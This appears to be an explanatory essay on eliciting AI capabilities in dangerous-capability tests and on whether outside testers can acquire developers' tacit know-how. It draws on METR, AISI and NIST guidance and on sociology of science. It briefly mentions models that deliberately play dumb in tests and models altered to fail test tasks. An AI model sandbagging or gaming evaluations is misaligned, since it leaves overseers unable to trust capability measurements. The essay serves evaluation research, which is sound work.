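# Elicitation Know-How Inside AI Developers and Whether Outside Testers Can Acquire It

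## Elicitation and the skill said to come only from working at an AI developer

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to show what it can do. It involves writing prompts, connecting the model to tools, building software that lets it act over many steps, and sometimes training it further. Elicitation matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests are sets of scored tasks that developers, governments and independent groups use to learn whether a model could, say, help someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon. Some people in the field think good elicitation depends on a knack people pick up inside the few companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. If they are right, outside testers, meaning people or organizations that don't work for a model's developer, will tend to score models too low.

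The suspicion makes sense because a test score always depends on both the model and the tester's setup. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### From a bare question to a tuned agent

Take a small hacking exercise of the kind called "capture the flag": a secret string, the flag, sits somewhere on a test computer, and whoever finds it passes. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes using this format extensively, partly because a program can check the answer. Suppose the flag is in a password-protected archive and the password is in an old configuration file two folders away. (The test that follows is invented, numbers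 included, but testers have reported failures like the ones in it.)

The tester starts by pasting in the task and reading the reply. The model can't use the computer, so it can only describe how someone might look for a flag, and it scores zero. Better prompting, such as asking it to plan first and split the problem into parts, improves the description, but the score is still zero.

So the tester adds a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of actions. Some sources call it a "harness", and a model running inside one is usually called an agent. The scaffold runs each command the model writes, returns the output and prompts the model for the next command. Now the model lists the files, finds the archive, tries a few passwords and then outputs a request for the right one. Nobody is there to answer, so the run ends and the score is still zero.

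That failure comes from post-training and has little to do with hacking ability. Post-training is the training a developer applies after the first large-scale training on text, to make the model follow instructions, use tools and reason. Asking the user for missing information is good behaviour in a chat product, but in this test it is a post-training artefact, meaning a habit left by post-training that affects the score without reflecting ability. After the tester adds a line to the prompt saying that no one will reply, the agent keeps searching, finds the configuration file and opens the archive in three runs out of ten.

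Allowing several attempts raises the figure again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1-0.7^5$, or about 0.83. The right number to report depends on the attacker. It is 0.83 for someone who can retry without consequence, and 0.3 for someone who would be exposed by a single failed attempt. *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk from the testing non-profit METR, describes the same ambiguity in real data. Models' scores levelled off when each run got more time, but kept climbing when METR took the best of a growing number of short runs.

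The last step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. The tester collects transcripts of successful runs on other exercises and trains the model on them, after which single runs succeed seven times in ten. A colleague who had stopped at the first scaffold would have reported a score of 0 instead of 0.7. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. Here it is at least 0.7, because a better tester might have scored higher still.

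Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. AISI warns in the same document that this happens when testers tune and score on the same tasks, so careful testers keep a held-out set of test items that nobody looks at while tuning the prompts and scaffolds.

The gains from elicitation can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that estimates they are comparable to multiplying a model's training compute by five to twenty. The METR talk reports "a very big difference" from a small amount of tailoring and scaffolding, but also that the size of the difference varies a lot.

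### The four skills

The tester in the example used skills in prompting, building scaffolds, fine-tuning for elicitation, and recognising post-training artefacts. A developer's employee has an advantage in all four, but some of these advantages are more interesting than others.

Employees of an AI developer have an advantage even in prompting, which seems the least exclusive elicitation skill because anyone with an account can practise it. They can look up the exact text format on which the model trained, and can try the same prompt on last month's version to see what changed. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which had early access to GPT-4, described the outsider's position in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview. Barnes said that a model can seem "much dumber" with the wrong format. An outsider sees only a low score and can't tell whether a weak model or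 a misplaced marker in the prompt caused it.

Developers' advantage with scaffolds comes from accumulated engineering. Under METR's (2024) testing guidelines, the model should at least be able to reason step by step, run commands and see their output, and manage tasks that involve more text than it can take in at once. METR supplied some baseline agents and said it expected developers to have "significantly better agents". Employees also see the scaffolds that colleagues tried and dropped, which are rarely published.

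However skilled they are, outside testers can't fine-tune a closed model without the developer's permission. Barnes called METR's work on GPT-4 "very limited" because METR had no fine-tuning access. The testers had to assume that OpenAI had made a reasonable effort and missed no easy improvements. Developers can go much further. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes how companies keep versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions purely for assessment, and may train these further on the capabilities of concern. Outsiders can practise on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, but they won't learn the quirks of a closed model that way.

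Recognising artefacts is the skill most likely to need inside experience. Barnes lists some easy cases: a model that gives up on a task, says it can't do this kind of thing, or puts a question to an absent user. Deciding which other failures to discount is harder. In the GPT-4 work, METR's testers corrected by hand the mistakes they expected simple further training to remove. They were less sure about others, such as invented facts that a model could avoid only by keeping track of what it knows. The Frontier Model Forum asks assessors to make a similar judgement, distinguishing failures caused by bad prompts or broken tools from limits that some attackers could sometimes get around, and from real barriers. Somebody on a post-training team may remember that a habit appeared after one change to the training data and went away after another, whereas an outsider sees only the finished model and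 has to guess where the habit came from.

Working at one developer also limits what a person can see. An AISI job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, mentions access to reasoning traces (the text models write while working through a problem) from several developers. Employees of one developer would not normally see their rivals' traces.

### Who makes the claim

Some statements lean toward the claim that nobody can learn elicitation properly without having worked at a frontier developer, and a pattern of hiring is consistent with it, but the claim is hard to find stated outright in print.

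AISI's early-lessons document comes closest. It lists what outside evaluators need, including regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the teams at the company "who have most experience" of evaluating the model. Elicitation techniques are among the topics to be covered. So an outside tester is saying that the developer knows something useful. But AISI also assumes that the developer can pass this knowledge on by talking, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the skill comes only from working at a developer. METR's remark about better agents is weaker evidence, because it concerns software that developers own and because METR described its recommendations at the time as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

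The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers' own assessors work closely with post-training teams to understand a model and how to elicit its capabilities. So a company's safety testers, like outside testers, may lack this knowledge until they ask the post-training team. The knowledge might be specific to that team rather than shared across the company.

The claim usually appears in policy writing as a premise. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, state that much of the expertise and data needed to develop evaluations is in the private sector, and they count high expertise among the advantages of having AI companies develop them. But their "private sector" also includes start-ups and specialist contractors, so the statement fits the claim only loosely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, worry that many frontier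 AI experts own shares in the companies that would need auditing, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They suggest, among other things, bringing in recent employees as subcontractors with a narrow technical remit, under a lead auditor who has no such tie.

The backgrounds of people at outside testing organizations don't show where they learned to elicit. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute has recruited technical experts "from top industry and academic labs", and one of its teams, Capabilities Post-Training, works to make sure the systems under test perform at the limit of current technology. Barnes worked at OpenAI before starting the project that became METR. But frontier developers employ many of the strongest machine-learning engineers, so an institute looking for strong engineers will hire from them whether or not the job taught those people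 anything special. AISI also lists academic labs alongside industry ones as a source of its experts.

The milder claim that a developer's staff start with an advantage in eliciting their own models' capabilities therefore has decent support. The stronger claim that people can learn this skill only by working at a developer rests mostly on inference from who gets hired and consulted.

### The case that outsiders can match or beat developers

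*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI and offensive hacking, argues that a developer's own evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because it measures what the developer's prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget managed to bring out. A third party with a better scaffold, more compute or "different intuitions" can exceed that result. The logic is hard to fault, since the best known result for a model is the best that anyone has achieved, and the developer is just one of those who have tried. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, largely concedes this. It advises its members to leave a margin in their assessments because outside techniques keep improving, often quickly after a release, and may within months bring out capabilities that were out of reach at launch.

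Another part of the opposing case is that outsiders' poor results may reflect poor testing conditions. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers reported getting days with a model where they once had weeks, and researchers often shared one rate-limited connection with other testing groups. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the testing group Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under AISI's own testing plan, work that takes a few days consists of automated runs, in which AISI has low confidence that it is seeing the model's best performance. Elicitation tailored to the model takes one to two weeks, and the most intensive work takes several weeks. On that schedule, even a team of former OpenAI staff would under-elicit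 a model in four days.

Brundage and colleagues point to academia as a source of auditors, because graduate students, post-docs and professors already have "many of the technical skills" that audits need and could get the rest from supplementary training. Thurnherr and colleagues expect that public bodies with enough resources can build expertise over time. Charnock and colleagues list as a security risk that evaluators who work with several companies might carry tacit knowledge (what people use in practice but have not put, or cannot put, into words) from one developer to another. That risk exists only if outsiders can pick up such knowledge.

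Much of this evidence is about what everyone outside the developer can find over months, whereas a pre-release tester is a single team with a deadline. Thousands of users could together elicit more from a model within months than its developer does, even if one team testing before release misses something the developer's post-training staff could have pointed out in an hour. The disagreement is over how much of the developer's knowledge a single outside team can acquire before its deadline, and how.

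### What a weak tester costs

Charnock and colleagues call a dangerous capability that exists but goes undetected a false negative. Poor elicitation produces false negatives, and the resulting report reads just like one on a model that lacks the capability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, and that testers never raise false alarms. If a skilled tester, who would detect the capability nine times in ten, finds nothing, the chance that the model has it falls to about 2%. If a weak tester, who would detect it three times in ten, finds nothing, the chance is still about 15%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes said of models that might deliberately play dumb that a test is of little use if it wouldn't go off when the model is dangerous. The same applies when a clumsy tester fails to elicit what a model can do.

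How skilled a tester needs to be at elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably out-elicit amateurs but might not match a nation state. A tester less skilled than a developer's staff may therefore be adequate for assessing misuse by amateurs but useless for assessing misuse by a nation state.

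### Written down, taught, or rediscovered

The claim that this skill comes only from working at an AI developer raises three questions, which can have different answers. Can people who have the skill write it down well enough that a stranger with the document does as well as its author? Can they teach it in person, through conversation, shared work or a change of employer? And can people without the document or a teacher work it out for themselves?

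A prompt format fits in one line of a document, so if outsiders don't have it, the developer has probably kept it private. Working beside someone with the skill may be how a person learns to sense that a failure is shallow and would go away with a little training. AISI, which calls elicitation "part science, part craft", has a written checklist of good practice. Its researchers also share failed experiments as well as successful ones, and a working group is still developing norms for the more intuitive elements. Testers can rediscover this know-how without a checklist or a colleague, but they need time with the model and enough access to make mistakes on it.

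Each answer also calls for a different remedy. If the skill can be written down, developers and institutes should publish better guides. If it passes only from person to person, outside testers need secondments, former employees, or long calls with the post-training team, along with rules for the conflicts of interest these create. If competent people can rediscover it, money should go to longer testing windows, fine-tuning access and compute.

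## How laser builders learned what papers left out

Decades before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous capabilities, sociologists asked whether an outsider can learn a skill from documents. A much-cited answer comes from a study of physicists trying to copy a laser.

### The TEA laser

A gas laser needs an electric discharge to energise its gas. Raising the gas pressure gives more power, but in dense gas the discharge tends to collapse into a spark. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had avoided this by sending very short pulses of current across the tube instead of along it. The device became known as the "TEA laser", short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

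In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. He gave the laboratories invented names and called the Canadian inventors "Origin".

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The available sources included a *New Scientist* note in January 1970, a journal article that June, and papers citing the article, which then appeared at a rate of about thirteen a quarter. The laboratories that succeeded learned through contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins traced twelve such links, most of which consisted of visits and phone calls. Four involved somebody moving to another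 laboratory for a while.

Part of the explanation is secrecy. A scientist at Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. No laboratory refused a visit outright, but some hosts withheld information by answering every question truthfully and volunteering nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

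Even willing hosts couldn't have told visitors everything, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant, and a scientist from Origin spotted this only because of previous experience. Hosts could also make the job sound harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously never managed to make them, and Collins estimates that this needlessly lost it perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

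People who had not built the laser themselves could not pass on how to build it. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but no working device, and both failed. If the same is true of AI models, a tester will learn little from a company's liaison officer, however many documents the officer has, and should ask to talk to the people who tuned the model.

Personal contact was not necessarily the only route. Collins allows that somebody could reinvent the laser without reading about it, and he notes that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version. The documents also improved, and a later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory set out to follow it, the staff first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after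 the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before anyone knew how that attempt turned out.

### Greasing a thread in Glasgow

Collins returned to the subject by studying a measurement that Western laboratories had failed to repeat for about twenty years. A crystal's quality factor, $Q$, expresses how slowly its vibrations die away. It is given by $Q=\pi f\tau$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\tau$ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. A team at Moscow State University reported values for sapphire of up to $4\times10^8$. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes experiments at roughly 40,000 vibrations a second. At that frequency, the highest Moscow value corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 53 minutes. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got beyond about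 $5\times10^7$, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

Mistakes in this experiment nearly always lower the reading. Energy leaks out of the crystal through the clamp, the remaining air and the thread that holds it, and hardly anything can accidentally add energy at the right frequency. Capability tests have a similar bias, at least when the testers keep a held-out set, because a badly formatted prompt can hide an ability but can't create one.

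A group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high $Q$. Working alone, the Glasgow team tried twenty ways of hanging a piece of Russian sapphire over three weeks and reached only $2\times10^7$. Checkhov then checked his notebooks and told them that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured a $Q$ above $10^8$, and one of the Glasgow team later did the same at Stanford with no Russian present.

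Some of what they learned could have been explained in an email. Checkhov hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and he accepted a poorer vacuum in exploratory runs, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each one. The greasing was harder to explain. The thread needed a fatty film where it touched the crystal, and the Moscow group's own book recommended pork fat, but the right amount can't be put into words. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that it worked better with some people's skin than with others'.

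The Glasgow group said that the main thing they had learned was patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same figure, they used to be tempted to accept it as the crystal's $Q$. Checkhov would carry on for days, making tiny adjustments, before he believed such a result. A tester who tries a few prompts, sees the scores level off and reports that level as the model's ability is doing what the group did before Checkhov arrived.

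Collins proposes an easy remedy, which is for scientists to report how hard a result was to get. They would state how many months and set-ups the first success took, and how many runs a typical measurement takes now. AI testers could likewise state how many prompts and scaffolds they tried before finding the one that produced the published score. Readers could then tell whether a score took an afternoon or a month to get.

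In July 1999 an Australian group also briefly mentioned an independent replication of the Russian result, with tungsten wire in place of silk. Here too, people obtained the result another way, though two decades after the Moscow group.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea behind both studies comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who held that we can know more than we can tell. His standard example is that we can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Collins had never heard of Polanyi when he wrote up the laser study, and a referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge.

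Collins later decided that the term "tacit knowledge" covered three different things, which he calls relational, somatic and collective in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. They feel the same to a learner and usually occur together.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". The person who has it is keeping it secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time, and then share it like any other information. Until they do, a learner needs contact with someone who has it, and even that may fail if neither of them thinks of the right question.

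Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could in principle describe what the rider's body does, but the description wouldn't keep a beginner upright. People learn this kind of knowledge through practice, and a teacher can help but can't transfer it directly.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part in the community's life. Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book uses the example of cycling. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding it through traffic is partly collective, because it depends on what other road users expect. Collins sees no way, for now, to write collective knowledge down. One reason, already in his laser paper, is that a list of every correct use of the symbol $x$ in algebra wouldn't tell a pupil how to use it in the next equation. Similarly,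 he says machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf may be and still be acceptable.

Other scholars dispute parts of Collins's account. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people come to understand one another can explain the same things without a collective kind of tacit knowledge. Pinch (2013) questions the conclusions Collins draws from some of his examples. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on relational tacit knowledge, which Collins finds the least theoretically interesting kind.

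Relational tacit knowledge deserves most of the attention in AI testing, partly because Collins now thinks that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. If he is right, the papers could have included much of what they left out, and his study is weaker evidence than it first seems that a skill can pass only from person to person.

### Could people forget how to build a nuclear weapon?

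MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, took Collins's idea much further. They argue that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense "have been uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention, even if they had the documents.

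Their evidence includes interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, which MacKenzie recounts at length in *Knowing Machines*. The interviewees said a new designer takes five years to become useful. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

The main objection is that several countries built the bomb without the original staff. The dates below are MacKenzie's, some of them approximate.

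| Programme | Work began | First test | What it had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's detailed diagram and description, but no experienced staff |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory |
| France | about 1955 | 1960 | Some physicists who had helped to produce the nuclear material, though not to design the weapon |
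| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |

All the later programmes took longer than the first, although their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this to the need to rebuild tacit knowledge. But the Soviet team, which had a document and no teachers, finished faster than the British, who had both former staff of the first programme and a manual compiled from their memories. Stalin gave the Soviet programme enormous priority, and each country also had to manufacture its own uranium or plutonium, so the completion times don't show how much personal contact helped, but they do make it hard to argue that contact was indispensable.

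The British case also shows how little know-how a former employee may bring. The former Los Alamos staff could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium, because none had done that job. A testing institute that hires from an AI developer faces the same problem if the recruit never worked on post-training.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that knowing a thing is possible encourages people to persist, that related industries such as nuclear power teach some of the same skills, and that a crude weapon might not need the elaborate programme that every country has so far chosen. An American experiment bears on the last point. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory picked three young physicists for their ignorance of the subject and had them work from unclassified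 sources. They produced a design, but only on paper, so they did not have to do the casting and machining that held up the Soviet and British teams.

Good equipment didn't remove the need for skill either. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs, but by 1991 it still had no settled design for a nuclear weapon. MacKenzie attributes the slow progress partly to an Israeli air raid on an Iraqi reactor and more generally to a shortage of skilled people.

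The argument survives only as a claim that missing tacit knowledge causes delay. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse. Delay hurts an outside tester who has the model for only a week.

### Sorting the elicitation skills

Of the four elicitation skills, prompting looks the most relational. A developer can keep its prompt format secret, and experienced prompters also have habits they wouldn't think to mention, such as always telling the model that nobody will answer its questions. Collins calls this "mismatched salience", where the expert doesn't realise the point needs saying and the novice doesn't know to ask. But anyone who reads the whole prompt can see the habit.

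Unlike a laser, a scaffold is code, so a tester who has the code has the scaffold. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working TEA laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. A copied scaffold should give the same scores, apart from random variation, if it runs the same model version with the same settings. The history of abandoned versions isn't in the code, but that knowledge is relational too, meaning a developer could write it down and mostly has no reason to.

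Fine-tuning is closer to the sapphire experiment. The training examples and settings are explicit, but someone has to judge whether a disappointing run means that the model lacks the ability or that the examples were poor, and how many more runs to try before giving up. Much of this skill is patience like Checkhov's, which an outsider could acquire by fine-tuning open-weight models.

Recognising post-training artefacts takes two kinds of knowledge. Knowing where a habit came from is relational, since someone on the post-training team could explain it in a sentence. Deciding which failures to discount requires a shared sense of what counts as a fair correction, which people probably acquire by arguing over many cases together. Of the four skills, this is the best candidate for collective knowledge. But the community that holds it needn't be inside an AI developer, and the UK institute's internal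 community of practice is one attempt to build such a community elsewhere.

None of the skills is somatic in any way that matters. A model can't tell whose fingers typed the prompt.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Of the laser study's findings, those on secrecy and unspoken habits apply best to AI developers. A developer can answer a tester's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, as Collins's physicists did with their visitors. A developer who wants to help may still leave out the detail that matters.

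The laser comparison fits elicitation poorly when it comes to the nature of the work. A record of Checkhov's week in Glasgow could have included every pressure and thread length, but not what enough grease felt like. A complete elicitation log contains everything sent to the model and everything it returned. The log still omits why the tester tried one thing and not another, and what made a failure look shallow, and it helps outsiders only if the developer releases it. But a reader who has the log and the model can rerun any step and change one line to see what happens, which no reader of a laser paper could do.

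Testers also get feedback much faster. Glasgow's twenty set-ups took three weeks. If a task takes the model five minutes, a tester can try twenty prompts in under two hours, or in a few minutes by running them in parallel. This speed favours people who have no teacher, because they can find by trial what someone might otherwise have told them. The advantage is smaller for fine-tuning and for tasks that take an agent many hours.

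Elicitation is harder than building a laser in one respect, because a tester with an unreleased model has no known figure to aim for. The builder of a laser knows whether it works, and Glasgow had Moscow's figure. One physicist told Collins that a person who didn't already know that a helium–neon laser could work "would never believe it", because getting one started takes so much patience. Collins calls a related difficulty the "experimenters' regress": when people disagree about what the right result is, they can't use the result to decide who did the experiment properly. In elicitation, this problem arises only when the model fails. If a model breaks into the test computer without having seen the answer, then it can do it, whoever wrote the prompt.

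### What to expect if the know-how is mostly relational

On this analysis, most elicitation know-how is relational, and the rest, which is used to judge failures, is collective. The analysis leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

A competent stranger who has a developer's prompts, its scaffold code and a note explaining the reasons behind them should get about the same scores as the developer on the same model and tasks. A guide that gives only general advice should help less, because it leaves out details of the particular model. If strangers with the full material still score much lower, colleagues at the developer are passing on something to each other that nobody has managed to write down.

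Outsiders who have never worked at a developer should close most of the gap with its staff if they get enough attempts and the same access. Their results should depend more on time with the model than on where they used to work. Software that searches through prompts and scaffolds should also find many of the same improvements, without instruction from experienced staff. If people could learn elicitation only at a developer, the gap would remain however long the outsiders or the software kept trying.

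Where testers can question a developer, a few specific answers from the people who did the tuning should help a lot, and general assurances from anyone else should help very little. If testers improve only after weeks of working alongside those people, the knowledge isn't mainly relational.

Even after all of this, two skilled teams that share every log will probably still disagree at times about which failures to discount. Working through cases together will probably bring their judgments closer, whether or not anyone on either team has worked for a developer.

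## What the written elicitation guides teach and what they leave to judgement

If people can put most elicitation know-how into words, the published guides should contain much of it. The main ones are METR's 2024 guidelines, AISI's July 2025 checklist, the draft AI 800-2 from the US standards agency NIST, and a document that an international network of government institutes finished in July 2026. METR's guidelines give the most detail on what to do with failed runs, which requires most of the judgement. The later guides are better on experimental method.

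### METR's procedure

METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without making the tester do all that work. A tester's own results could understate this, because someone might steal the model and fine-tune it, users might find prompts that no tester thought of, or the developer might have altered the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. METR therefore has testers do the basic elicitation, look at why the remaining runs fail, and give the model credit for the failures that a little more work would fix.

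The basic work starts with fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. Most outside testers can't do this with closed models. The tester then adds the best available scaffold and, if there are several versions of the model or scaffold, uses whichever scores highest. The model should now be at least as good as earlier models at simple tasks, such as using a tool in the right format. If it isn't, the tester has more basic work to do.

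Next, the tester runs the agent on a development set, which contains tasks for trying things out and is separate from the test set that produces the final score. The tester then sorts the agent's failures on the development set into three types.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any task, so it is weak evidence about the model's ability. For example, the agent might refuse on ethical grounds, wait for somebody's approval, or submit an answer without checking it when it has plenty of budget left. Bugs count too, such as a scaffold that cuts off the end of the instructions.

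A trade-off is a problem with an easy fix that might do harm on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step may use up its budget of tokens (small chunks of text). Telling it to hurry would help on this task but make it do worse on tasks that need care.

A real failure has no obvious fix. The agent misunderstands a technical concept, say, or can't make use of something it read earlier.

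Testers fix every spurious failure, including those on the test set, where they can repair the problem and rerun the task, patch the mistake and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They make a "good-faith best effort" to overcome real failures on the development set, but real failures on the test set still count as failures. They can treat trade-offs like spurious failures, or try to fix them during development and count any that remain on the test set as real. They have to choose during development, before they can see which option gives the more convenient score.

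There is also a rule that development ends when the tester has fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with either every major type of failure or the five most important causes, with new types appearing in their place.

### One hundred runs, several permitted scores

In this invented example, an agent makes 100 runs on a test set. Forty succeed, 15 fail spuriously, 20 fail because of trade-offs and 25 are real failures.

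Two testers with the same model and the same transcripts can both follow METR's guidelines and report different scores. One who counts only the spurious failures as successes reports 55, while one who decided during development to patch over trade-offs as well reports 75.

The scores are lower if the tester reruns the repaired tasks instead of counting them as successes, because an agent that stopped to ask a question might later have failed for a real reason. Of the 85 runs with no spurious failure, 40 (47%) succeeded. If the 15 repaired runs do equally well, about seven of them succeed and the score is 47. By the same reasoning, repairing and rerunning the trade-offs too gives about 62. The permitted scores therefore range from 47 to 75 even if testers agree about every failure.

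Now a second tester reads the same transcripts. In one run, the agent hit an error, dropped its approach and soon gave up with most of its budget left. The first tester called this failure spurious, and METR's list of spurious failures includes giving up with plenty of budget left. The second tester thinks it is better described as a trade-off, because METR's list of trade-offs includes abandoning an approach too easily, and an agent that never abandons an approach will waste its budget on hopeless ideas. The guidelines support both classifications. Suppose that after many such cases the second tester has moved several runs from the first two types into the third.

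| | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 40 | 40 |
| Spurious failures | 15 | 9 |
| Trade-offs | 20 | 12 |
| Real failures | 25 | 39 |
| Score if only spurious failures count as successes | 55 | 49 |
| Score if trade-offs count as well | 75 | 61 |

If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 70 or more, whether the model needed them would depend on who sorted the failures and on a choice that METR leaves open. A report that gave all four counts would at least let readers redo the calculation. METR asks for something similar, a written explanation of every test run that scored below the maximum.

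METR offers some help with telling spurious failures from real ones. A failure of disposition (a bad habit rather than a missing skill) is spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, if GPT-4 could learn to recognise examples of it, and if it keeps happening in mostly the same direction. An agent that always underestimates its budget has a spurious problem, while one that sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low has a real one. Not knowing today's date is also spurious, because one line in every prompt would fix it, but lacking a hint that matters for only one task is a real problem.

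These rules are sensible, but METR had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It also had not tested whether the three types are natural groups or respond to fixes as expected, so it called its recommendations informed guesses. METR labels the whole collection version 0.1 on its *Resources* page, which presents the guidelines. It warns there that the score will be too low if testers misclassify fixable failures or if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure, and too high if they wrongly treat failures as spurious. METR hoped that a small team could do the work in a month, "once they're set up and experienced at conducting these kinds of evaluations", so it wrote the guidelines for people who already have some of the skill.

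### Red flags and a signed statement

Before reporting a score, testers look for signs that something went wrong. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that they tuned the agent to the development tasks. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on repeated attempts at a task may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software keeps crashing. An agent that fails even fairly easy tasks may be badly elicited. If the total score falls noticeably after testers remove or redo runs they considered spurious, METR counts that as evidence of gaming, because these corrections should never make a model look weaker.

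METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model first, to see whether the score is about what people would expect.

Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't think another team is likely to beat their test score by much. METR concedes that nobody can be sure, because a team that tried a hundred strategies might find one that gave a large gain within a week. The testers need only vouch that no known approach would predictably produce such a gain that quickly.

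An unskilled tester can sign this declaration honestly and still miss easy improvements, because someone who has never seen a good scaffold knows of fewer of them than someone who has built ten. METR's remedy is to have another team check the declaration afterwards by trying to raise the score. A higher score would show that the first team had left an elicitation gap, though a failure to raise it wouldn't prove that there was none.

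### What AISI and NIST add

AISI's checklist treats elicitation as a series of experiments. Researchers choose a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They also guard against data leakage, where information about the test items gets into the tuning. AISI spent two months standardising these practices across its teams, partly because earlier results were hard to compare.

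The checklist also covers what AISI calls "elicitation craftsmanship". Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and try every prompting technique that might help. This overlaps with METR's guidance on basic elicitation work and spurious failures, and it is where a checklist helps least. AISI observes that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so last year's best prompt may not help with this year's model. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and the norms for its more intuitive parts are still evolving.

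NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft is meant mainly for technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI and outside testing organizations. It sets out nine practices for automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores. The practices cover choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

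The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 refers to elicitation as "performance optimization". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists it as one of four principles for designing a test, along with comparability, similarity to real use, and cost control. These principles conflict. For example, the easiest way to compare two models is to give them the same prompt, but that prompt may suit only one of them.

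The draft is more concrete about settings that change a score. The Box Commons, a small standards group, praises the draft's coverage of agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), including scaffolds, limits on tokens, time and cost, and rules for when an open-ended task should end. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model that can search may find the answers online.

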